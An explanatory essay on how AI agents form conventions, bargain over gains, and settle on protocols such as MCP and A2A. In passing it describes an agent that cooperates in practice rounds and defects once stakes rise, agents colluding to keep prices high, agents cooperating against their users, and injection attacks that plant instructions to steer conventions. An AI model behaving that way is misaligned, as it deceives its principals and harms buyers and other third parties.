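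The researchers tested three 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups running on each model converged on a single letter, all but the Llama 2 groups within about 15 rounds of play across the population. Llama 3 groups also converged with as many as 200 agents, or with all 26 letters to choose from.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they strongly preferred "A" from the start, which made it a focal point, and their groups always converged on it. But groups also favored some letters when individual agents had no clear preference. Given only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, yet all 40 groups converged on M.

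Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to how agents respond to mixed experiences. After an agent had failed twice, first by playing M when its partner played Q and then by playing Q when its partner played M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in this history, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Such differences made M slightly more common, and because agents nearly always repeated a choice that had worked, M then took over. The bias was less clear for Claude, whose groups chose M in 26 runs and Q in 14. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

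A developer who tested one agent alone would therefore see no preference and fail to predict the convention its agents would form together. The favored letters also varied between models, so two companies' agents might learn different conventions before they interacted. The study didn't mix models, so it doesn't show what would happen when those agents did interact. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

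### Agents that never change

In another experiment, Ashery and colleagues started with groups that already agreed on a letter and added agents that always played the other one. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
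| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, so a convention can be unstable even when nobody is trying to change it.

Both letters earned the same reward, so an agent that knew what everyone was playing would switch only if more than half of the others had. A smaller group can be enough to start a change because agents judge by a few recent meetings. Suppose 5 of 24 agents always play M and the others start with Q. By chance, about 7% of the others will find that at least three of their last five partners played M. If those agents switch, M becomes more common, and more agents find that most of their recent partners played it. The committed agents never switch back, so the others keep meeting partners who play M.

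A company that runs a fifth of the agents in some market might therefore impose the convention it prefers by making its agents refuse to adapt. It might also impose one unintentionally, since the copy-matching program and "always slot 1" never adapt. Ashery and colleagues also warn that outsiders could influence a convention through injection attacks, which plant instructions in text that agents read.

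Committed agents can also help a population reach a better convention. In the example with schemes A and B, supporters of A need to make up just over a third of the population, while supporters of B need just over two thirds. This advantage disappears when the parties disagree about which convention is better.

### Separate groups and separate conventions

People form different conventions when they interact mostly with their neighbors. Young describes an experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in which 24 to 96 people repeatedly tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. When anyone could meet anyone, one name typically took over within 25 rounds. When each person met only the four nearest people in a ring, several names survived in different parts of the ring, with five in the representative run that Young shows. Each person was coordinating well with nearly everyone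 they met, so few had a reason to change.

AI agents could divide in the same way if they deal mostly with agents on the same platform. Suppose 12 agents use scheme A, 28 use scheme B, and the two groups then begin to meet at random. Only 30% of all the agents use A, which is below the tipping point, so the A users switch to B, although every agent would have received twice the payoff under A. If the groups had 15 and 25 members instead, the B users would switch to A, so the result depends on how large each group happened to be when they met.

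Advocates of emergence can reply that the groups at least end up with one convention without anyone having to negotiate, but this holds only if the programs can still adapt. Two groups of programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves would keep defecting against each other until their developers revised them.

### Conventions when interests conflict

Repeated play can produce a convention even when the parties want different ones. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning developed conventions for resolving conflicts, though the conventions' stability and efficiency depended on the agents' payoffs.

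Young describes a 2014 bargaining experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which six buyers repeatedly divided 17 units with a computerized seller. Buyer and seller made their demands at the same time, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 17. Before each demand, a buyer saw some of the seller's recent demands to that buyer's contacts. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers came to demand the same amount for four rounds in a row, which took 33 rounds on average.

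The buyers' share varied from 9 to 14 units, so the process produced agreement without favoring any particular division. Part of the difference came from how much the buyers could see. Average demands were about 10% higher when each buyer had four contacts than when a central buyer had five and the others had only one.

Young's theory predicts this because people with little information change their minds more easily. One unusually high demand is half the evidence for a buyer who has seen only two past demands, but a tenth for a buyer who has seen ten. By the same reasoning, a company that pools the records of all its agents could get better terms than one whose agents each learn alone. An emergent convention can therefore favor one side even though nobody designed it to.

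### Encounters that happen only once

Learning from experience is no help if the first failure is a disaster. In Clifton's example of a threat, the target can learn that it misjudged the threatener only after the threatener carries it out. Two AI systems that deal with each other only once, over something very valuable, have no earlier rounds to learn from.

Developers could let their agents practice first where mistakes do little harm. Ashery and colleagues suggest that simulated cooperative games could help developers tune how their agents behave. For instance, agents from several companies might schedule thousands of simulated meetings before they schedule real ones. If the companies only need to choose between two equally good wordings of a program, what the agents learn should still work when the stakes are higher, because no company ever gains from a mismatch.

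Practice is weaker evidence when one side could gain by behaving differently later. Suppose an agent cooperates in 100 practice rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and then plays a final round where every payoff is 1,000 times as large. Cooperating in practice gained it at most 200 points compared with mutual defection. Defecting against a cooperator in the final round would gain it 1,000 points more than cooperating. An agent could therefore cooperate in every practice round and still defect in the final one.

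Developers can partly address this problem if their programs can read each other's code. After the practice rounds, each developer could stop its agent from learning and publish the resulting program, including its memory. Other programs could then check whether it treats large payoffs differently, if the code is simple enough to analyze. The developers would still have to agree on when to stop the learning and how to verify that the published version is the one they deploy.

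## How the choice of protocol divides the gains

Two developers who write incompatible versions of the copy-matching program want the same thing, so both can benefit from an obvious choice, a standard, or a learned convention. In the Scheduling Game, each principal also cares which slot the assistants choose. The more often developers face conflicts like this, the less they can expect from any method of matching their programs, because someone will have a reason to resist the match.

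*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) classifies such problems by how far the parties' interests conflict. In a pure coordination problem, several outcomes are efficient and the parties don't mind which one they reach. In a *bargaining problem*, they prefer different ones. A bargaining problem is *symmetric* if swapping the parties' payoffs in any available outcome gives another available outcome. The Scheduling Game is symmetric, so a shared coin toss between slots 1 and 2 is a natural compromise for the principals. An asymmetric bargaining problem may have no such compromise, and reasonable people can disagree about which outcome is fair.

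### Four selection rules

Suppose two principals can divide the gains from cooperation in any way that gives them nonnegative payoffs u₁ and u₂ satisfying u₁ + 2u₂ = 6. Each point principal 2 gains lowers principal 1's payoff by two points. Principal 1 can get at most 6 and principal 2 at most 3. If their programs fail to coordinate, both get 0.

The table applies four common selection rules to this problem. Here d₁ and d₂ are the principals' payoffs at the disagreement outcome, and m₁ and m₂ are the most each could get.

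| Selection rule | What it selects | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The efficient outcome where (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Egalitarian | The efficient outcome where the smaller of the two gains is largest | 2 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | The largest total, u₁ + u₂ | 6 | 0 |

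Nash's rule maximizes the product of the gains, u₁ × (6 − u₁)/2, so principal 1 gets 3 and principal 2 gets 1.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each principal half of its maximum, which produces the same split. The egalitarian rule equalizes the gains, so each principal gets 2. The utilitarian rule gives everything to principal 1, because principal 1 gains two points for every point that principal 2 gives up.

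Principal 1 prefers the utilitarian rule, and principal 2 prefers the egalitarian one. If each submits a program that insists on its favorite, the programs choose different outcomes and both principals get nothing. Each principal can still think insisting is worthwhile, as in the Scheduling Game.

Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule agree here, but they often differ. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two agents divide a fixed amount and one is risk-averse, so its payoff is the square root of its share. Nash's rule gives the other agent 66.7% of the amount, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 61.8%. If two programs insisted on different rules, both could end up with nothing, even though the rules differ by less than 5% of the total.

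A principal can also manipulate some rules by misreporting the scale of its payoffs. In the example with u₁ + 2u₂ = 6, principal 1 gets 3 instead of 2 under the egalitarian rule if it reports half its true payoffs. Under the utilitarian rule, principal 2 gets 3 instead of 0 if it reports three times its true payoffs. This doesn't work under Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, whose outcomes don't depend on the units of payoff.

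But Nash's rule has a drawback for developers who keep improving their programs, because a new option can leave one party worse off. Suppose the principals can reach (0, 4), (3, 3), (4, 0) or any lottery among them. Nash's rule selects (3, 3). If an upgrade adds the outcome (4, 2.8), Nash's rule selects that instead, and principal 2 loses 0.2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would raise both payoffs to about 3.08. A principal might therefore resist an upgrade under Nash's rule that it would welcome under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

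Surveys of what people consider fair haven't settled the choice. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. In a March 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues call the evidence on people's preferences inconclusive.

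### Agents trained to be fair in different ways

Stastny, Lyzhov and their coauthors call it *normative disagreement* when developers train their agents on incompatible ideas of what makes an outcome good. They tested its effects in four environments. Two of these, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point by taking any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its color, so both do well if each takes only its own color.

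The other two environments are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs from both concerts lie on the line u₁ + 2u₂ = 6 from the earlier illustration, but the players can reach only the segment between Bach at (4, 1) and Stravinsky at (2, 2). The utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and the other two rules select equal turns between the concerts, for an average payoff of (3, 1.5).

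The remaining environment is a modified Coin Game. Some coins require both players to take them together, which produces the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. The other player can take certain coins alone. A rule designed to promote equality lets the disadvantaged player do this sometimes, but an agent trained only to maximize the total payoff may treat it as cheating.

The researchers used two learning methods. In LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), each agent considers how changing its own behavior will affect what the other learns, and nobody specifies a selection rule. The other method, a form of tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximize a chosen measure of welfare and another to punish. An agent follows the welfare policy until it detects a deviation, then switches to the punishing one. Some of these agents maximized the total payoff, and others maximized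 the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

Agents from separate training runs usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. In the bargaining problems they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a measure of welfare, and much worse if they didn't. The working draft gives average payoffs for Bach or Stravinsky, based on 40 training runs for each method:

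| Agents | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Both utilitarian | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both averse to inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one averse to inequality | (not applicable) | 0, 0 |

The LOLA agents lost about half their payoffs even though they all came from the same algorithm. Some runs settled on Bach, others on Stravinsky, and others on taking turns. Developers could therefore end up with incompatible rules without choosing one.

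The results for the explicit rules come from favorable conditions. The researchers discarded runs in which a supposedly utilitarian agent had learned the egalitarian outcome, and every agent knew the other's payoffs. Real developers might not notice that training had produced the wrong rule. But the agents couldn't talk to each other, and a conversation might have revealed the disagreement.

### What flexibility costs

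To reduce these failures, the researchers gave the tit-for-tat agents a list of acceptable measures of welfare. Each agent starts with one measure and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following a different one on the list. It punishes only behavior that doesn't fit any measure on the list. In Bach or Stravinsky, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no measure in common.

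Gains were also large in the modified Coin Game. The researchers scored each pair of agents from 0 (failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best result under one of the two measures). A utilitarian agent paired with one that cared about inequality scored 0.12, but the score rose to 0.69 when the second agent accepted both measures.

But an agent that accepts several rules lets a stubborn partner choose among them. The working draft shows this with a simple protocol in which each agent announces the rules it will accept, and a shared random choice picks one that both accept. The payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky were:

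| | Player 2 accepts only utilitarian | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts only equality** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players accept both rules, they average (3, 1.5). Player 1 could then get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian rule, and player 2 could get 2 by accepting only equality, but if both do this, they get nothing. Either player does better by insisting on their preferred rule if they think the other is more than two-thirds likely to accept both. If each insists a third of the time, neither can do better by changing, and they get nothing one time in nine.

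Better engineering can't remove the conflict entirely, because an agent that does better against stubborn partners must give other developers a reason to be stubborn. Suppose two utilitarian agents are in equilibrium with each other, and so are two egalitarian agents. If player 1 submits a utilitarian agent and player 2 an egalitarian one, player 1 can get at most 2. If it could get more, it would have a reason to switch away from its agent in the egalitarian pair, so that pair would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can get at most 1. Renegotiation can guarantee these payoffs, (2, 1), under the assumptions described earlier, but they fall short of either efficient outcome.

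### Language models in bargaining problems

Later experiments suggest that language models face the same trade-off. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the board game Diplomacy so that players earn points for territory they hold without armies. Players can then all gain by disarming, but they disagree about who should get which territory. Most of the agents disarmed and did well together, but programs designed to exploit them could do so easily. In games without these programs, all the agents used the same model, so the results don't show how often agents from different developers would fail to agree.

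*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in single-round games without communication, after telling each model that its counterpart was a copy of itself. On the paper's scale, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types of game, but between 0.47 and 0.60 in three others, including a version of Bach or Stravinsky. A small open-weight model, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88 in that version, close to the worst possible result. Two copies that reason alike may fail to coordinate in such a game because both insist on their preferred option or both give way.

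Repetition seems to help, as all the models in *FAIRGAME* (2025) gradually coordinated better over repeated rounds of such a game. But *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes an earlier study in which language models did poorly at it even with repetition.

Models may also make modest demands when an equal split is available. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. When models played each other in bargaining games, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. Most pairs of such demands add up to no more than the total, although two demands of 40% leave a fifth of it unclaimed. The models differed far more in how often they cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 1.5% to 71.5% of the time, and the more cooperative ones didn't demand less in bargaining. Equal division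 is an easy focal point, so these results are weak evidence about cases where several unequal divisions seem fair.

### When one side has a stronger agent

A principal may get worse terms because the protocol favors the other side or because the other side's model negotiates better. To tell these apart, researchers have to change either the protocol or the models while keeping the other fixed.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) kept the rules fixed and varied the models. In December 2025, 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings without human approval of individual deals. The company ran four versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals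 worth just over $4,000.

People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

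The participants didn't seem to notice the gap. They rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was small and came from one company, and the price estimates could overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger Qwen models got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

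Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, varying both the models and the terms of negotiation. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how high demand would be. The prompt told both agents how quickly each side's payoff would shrink with delay. The table shows how several changes affected the buyer's share of the gains.

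| What the researchers changed | Buyer's share before | Buyer's share after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini buys from GPT-5.2, then they swap roles | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-Max buys from Gemini 3 Pro, then they swap roles | 61.2% | 79.0% |
| The seller makes the first offer, then the buyer does | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Delay costs the buyer more, then the seller more | 40.2% | 70.9% |
| Two GPT-5-mini agents exchange messages, then only numbers | 41.9% | 51.3% |

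The first two rows show the effect of the models, since the rules stayed the same. The stronger OpenAI model got better terms in both roles. Across companies, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of the terms it got, and of the three flagships, Alibaba's was the weakest seller.

The last three rows compare different terms for the same models. The order of offers hardly mattered, but the cost of delay mattered more than any change of model in the table. A protocol that sets a common deadline or a common cost of delay could therefore affect the division more than a model upgrade would. But in Liang and Xu's analysis, buyer type, first offer, delay and model tier together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares.

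A protocol could also limit a stronger model's advantage by leaving less to negotiate. If both models apply the same selection rule to payoffs that an inspector has verified, they should calculate the same division. The stronger model might still gain by presenting its payoffs more cleverly to the inspector. None of these experiments tested such an arrangement.

### Developers, their customers and outsiders

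So far we have treated each developer and its principal as one party, but they may want different things. A developer whose customers are mostly sellers has a reason to support a protocol that favors sellers. A developer that supplies both buyers and sellers may care more about completing deals than about who gains from them.

A developer can also influence how its own customers divide the gains. When Liang and Xu paired each model with a copy of itself, buyers got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A buyer and a seller who chose the same developer could get an uneven division that neither asked for. These figures apply to particular models and prompts and may change with each release.

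People outside the agreement may lose even when both principals gain. Suppose two sellers have agents that set the price of the same product at $7 or $8. Each unit costs $4 to make. At $7, 100 people buy. At $8, only 80 do, and the other 20 value the product at $7.50. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, or divide equally if the prices match. The sellers' profits, in dollars, are:

| | Seller 2 charges $8 | Seller 2 charges $7 |
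|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges $8** | 160, 160 | 0, 300 |
| **Seller 1 charges $7** | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the sellers. Ordinary sellers who meet once would charge $7, but copy-matching programs can keep the price at $8, which earns each seller $10 more. The 80 people who still buy at $8 each pay $1 more, or $80 in total. The other 20 no longer buy, and each loses the $0.50 they would have gained from buying at $7, or $10 in total. Cooperation therefore leaves the sellers $20 better off and the buyers $90 worse off.

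All four selection rules would select the higher price here, because they count only the sellers' payoffs. Mukobi and colleagues distinguish cooperation that benefits everyone from agreements that benefit the parties but harm other people. Affonso notes that simple pricing algorithms have already learned to collude in research settings. A protocol that helps agents cooperate could make collusion easier, although competition law may restrict what sellers' agents can agree on. If the agents have aims of their own, their cooperation may also work against the interests of the people they serve.

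### How to measure the conflict

Most of this evidence comes from games that researchers chose because the players' interests conflict, so it doesn't show how common or how large such conflicts will be. Developers could start by listing real tasks, estimating the payoffs and calculating what each selection rule would give. In the example with u₁ + 2u₂ = 6, principal 1 loses a third of its payoff if the parties move from Nash's rule to the egalitarian one, and all of it if cooperation fails. If the rules typically differed by only a few percent, most developers would have little reason to hold out for the one they prefer. But they might still fail to agree, since focal points can weaken when the parties' payoffs differ by as little as 1%.

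It would also help to know how often each company changes sides. Suppose the payoffs in the example are in money and every company is principal 1 half the time and principal 2 the other half. Each company then averages 2 under the egalitarian rule, 2.25 under Nash's and 3 under the utilitarian one, so all should prefer the utilitarian rule. The conflict is more serious if some companies nearly always buy and others nearly always sell. Records of existing transactions could show which pattern is more common.

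A more direct test would have several companies separately build agents for the same two tasks, one where their interests match and one where they conflict. If the agents failed much more often in the second task, the extra failures would show the effect of the conflict beyond that of ordinary mismatches. The companies could then repeat the test with each model under each protocol, in both roles, and measure gains and losses for third parties as well as the principals. Researchers would have to calculate these instead of relying on satisfaction surveys, because Project Deal participants with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair.

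## Whether an early choice can be reversed

Tests like these take time, and developers will keep deploying agents in the meantime. Some people would therefore set a standard early, so that agents can cooperate now. Others would wait until developers know which schemes work best and whom each one favors. The dispute depends largely on how easily developers could replace a bad standard. If it were easy, they would have little reason to wait, but if it were hard, a hasty choice might harm them for years.

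### Why nobody wants to move first

Some products, such as telephones, become more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones. Economists call this a network effect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) showed that expectations can then decide which product wins, because buyers choose the network they expect to be large and their choices make it large. The paper also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society.

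Suppose 100 systems all use an old scheme in which each compatible partner is worth 1, so each system gets 99 from its 99 partners. A new scheme makes each partner worth 1.5, but it is incompatible with the old one.

| Systems that have moved | Value to each system that moved | Value to each system that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 99 |
| 1 | 0 | 98 |
| 41 | 60 | 58 |
| 68 | 100.5 | 31 |
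| 100 | 148.5 | (none) |

A system that switches alone falls from 99 to 0, although each would rise to 148.5 if they all switched together. In this situation, called lock-in, users stay with a standard because no one gains by leaving alone, even if all would gain by leaving together.

A large enough group can reverse the early choice by switching protocols together. Once 41 systems have switched, none of them gains by going back, and each of the others gains by following. But until the others follow, the 41 get only 60 each, down from 99 before the switch. A group needs at least 68 members to be better off immediately.

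*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that users stuck like this can escape if they all want the change, know each other's preferences, and decide one after another. If 99 systems have moved, the last one will too, because it would get 148.5 instead of 0. The second-to-last can predict this, so it moves if the 98 before it have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system, so the first can safely move.

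The argument fails if the first system isn't sure what the others want. If it thinks that either all the others will follow or none will, moving is worthwhile only if the chance that they follow is above two thirds (99 divided by 148.5). Every system might privately favor the new scheme and still wait for someone else to start. Farrell and Saloner found that talking solves this problem when everyone wants the same change, but can make it worse when some users prefer the old standard.

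*Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) added users who arrive over time. Existing users, the *installed base*, attract newcomers to the old standard, and the first people to choose a new one bear most of the burden of being incompatible. But users can also move too readily, because they ignore the effect on those they leave behind. Suppose 20 of the 100 systems in the example can't change because nobody maintains them anymore. If the other 80 move, each gains 19.5, for a total of 1,560. The 20 that remain fall from 99 to 19 each, for a total loss of 1,600, so the change does slightly more harm than good.

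### Early accidents and the keyboard dispute

Early adoption can also determine the standard without anyone deliberately choosing it. W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied people who arrive in random order and choose between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half of all developers have a natural preference for scheme A and half for scheme B, and the preference is worth as much to a developer as five extra partners. At first each developer chooses its favorite. Once one scheme leads by six, every new developer chooses it, so the lead can only grow. A scheme reaches that lead after 36 arrivals on average, so a few dozen early choices can determine which scheme thousands of later developers use, even if the other would have served them better.

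Economists have argued for decades about whether this happens, mostly using the keyboard as their example. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the QWERTY layout won because of its early start. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak developed a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which the Dvorak layout's extra speed paid for a typist's retraining within ten days of full-time work.

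Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found serious flaws in the Navy study and noted that Dvorak, who stood to profit from his patent, was serving as a Navy expert on this kind of research. In a better-controlled 1956 government study, typists who had retrained on Dvorak's layout improved less with further practice than QWERTY typists did. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that anyone who would profit from a better standard has a reason to pay others to adopt it.

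Their criticism greatly weakens the most famous example of lock-in to a bad standard, but it doesn't refute the theory. It also draws attention to the size of the loss. If the new scheme in the example were only 5% better, the first system to switch would need to be over 95% sure that the others would follow. Developers would probably stay with the old scheme, but they wouldn't lose much. With a 50% improvement, a sponsor could compensate the first 41 systems for the 39 points each loses per period while it waits. The compensation would total about 1,600 points per period, whereas the group gains 4,950 per period once everyone has moved. The sponsor would still need a way to collect some of that gain.

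### How the modem makers reached a common standard

In 1997, manufacturers began selling modems that could receive data over telephone lines at up to 56 kilobits per second. U.S. Robotics sold a technology called X2, while Rockwell and Lucent backed an incompatible one called K56flex. A customer got the higher speed only if their internet provider had equipment of the same type. Otherwise the connection fell back to an older standard that both sides supported, at about 34 kilobits per second.

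*Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2006) found that an internet provider was less likely to choose a modem technology if more of its local competitors had chosen it, apparently because being different reduced competition for customers. The market stayed split until 1998, when the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, brought the sides together on a common standard, V.90. Many modem owners could then upgrade with new software.

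In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) distinguished three kinds of contest that call for different tactics. If both firms would rather compete than agree on a standard, each tries to build an early lead, attract makers of related products, announce its own products early and promise low prices. If both want a common standard but each prefers its own, each can commit to its own or offer concessions, such as cheap licenses, a hybrid design or a promise to develop future versions jointly. If a small firm wants compatibility but a dominant firm doesn't, the dominant firm may try to prevent it by enforcing its patents or repeatedly changing its technology.

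Developers of cooperative programs should mostly be in the second situation, which has the same structure as the Scheduling Game. But a company that already has many compatible agents could behave like the dominant firm. It could make frequent small changes to its programs to cut off rivals whose programs check for an exact text, and call each change routine maintenance.

### What converters change

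A converter lets users of one standard work with users of another, usually with some loss of quality. Suppose a converter makes cooperation between systems on different schemes worth 0.8 per partner. The first of the 100 systems to move then gets 79.2 from its 99 partners instead of nothing. The rest gain by following once 23 systems have moved, compared with 40 without the converter.

But Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, showed that converters can also leave users worse off overall. Suppose 100 systems all use scheme A and each partner is worth 1 point to a system, but the developers of 20 systems prefer scheme B by 12 points. Without a converter, those 20 stay with A, because even if they switched together they would get only 31 points each instead of 99. With a converter that preserves 90% of a partner's value, they would each get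 103 by switching, a gain of 4. The other 80 systems would lose 2 points each, because they could reach the 20 only through the converter. In total, the 20 would gain 80 points, but the other systems would lose 160.

The developers who leave have no reason to consider the loss they impose on others. A good converter therefore makes a bad standard easier to abandon, but it can also split users who had agreed on a good one. The same paper found that a firm controlling one of the technologies may deliberately make conversion expensive.

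### MCP and A2A since 2024

Agent developers have faced similar choices about how their systems exchange messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Both are protocols in the engineering sense because they specify how software communicates, not which outcome it should choose.

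Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in June (Rijo, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, 2026). IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026), and IBM's BeeAI framework now communicates through A2A adapters (Winland, *AIエージェントの通信にA2Aプロトコルを使用する*, an IBM tutorial). The merger ended a possible standards war about four months after A2A's launch, before A2A had a stable version. Merging then was probably much easier than it would have been once each protocol had a large installed base.

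The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of organizations supporting A2A rose from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year. An organization can support a protocol without using it much, but some uses will be hard to undo. Huawei, for instance, has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant and the agents inside other companies' apps.

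Both protocols have nevertheless made large changes that older software can't handle. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026. Ghumare writes in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong in its details. For example, the label for a task in progress changed from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", according to the second part of that guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. A program that looks for the old label will miss the new one.

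MCP made a more fundamental change when it stopped requiring sessions. Originally, a client and a server had to open a session before doing any work, and the server gave the client an identifier to include in every later request. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains that this suited one client and one server on a single machine. On a large service, it tied each client to whichever server held its session, so operators couldn't freely spread requests across servers. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* quotes a contributor who traces the design to an earlier protocol meant for programs on one computer. The design was reasonable for the uses its designers knew about, but it became a serious obstacle within two years.

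*The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced that MCP had dropped its opening exchange and sessions, and that each request would instead carry the necessary information itself. By then, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. The release also introduced a formal policy for retiring features, with a minimum window of twelve months.

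A widely used standard can evidently change a basic part of its design, but MCP's change is weak evidence that developers could reverse a bad cooperation standard. MCP's maintainers could publish one new version for everyone, operators who wanted to grow had a clear reason to adopt it, and nobody's share of a deal depended on whether a server kept sessions. Download counts also don't show how many deployed systems have moved to the new version.

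In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*). A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) promised that neutral governance would let teams build "without platform lock-in", meaning dependence on one vendor. Neutral governance can reduce that dependence, but network effects can still lock users into a standard that nobody owns, as David argued of QWERTY.

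The two protocols may also come to overlap. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists "agentic messaging primitives" among MCP's priorities, which is close to what A2A already provides. In November 2026, MCP's maintainers moved to two releases a year. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) explains that the people who maintain its software development kits need to know when the specification will stop changing. By then A2A had reached version 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

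### What these protocols leave open

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. The agent uses MCP to check the restaurant's inventory and A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) structures the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) proves that someone authorized the payment.

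| Protocol | What it specifies | What the parties still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | How an application uses tools, data and prompts | How agents should treat one another |
| A2A | How agents describe themselves, exchange messages and track tasks | Which proposals to make or accept |
| UCP | The data that a checkout needs | Whether the price is fair |
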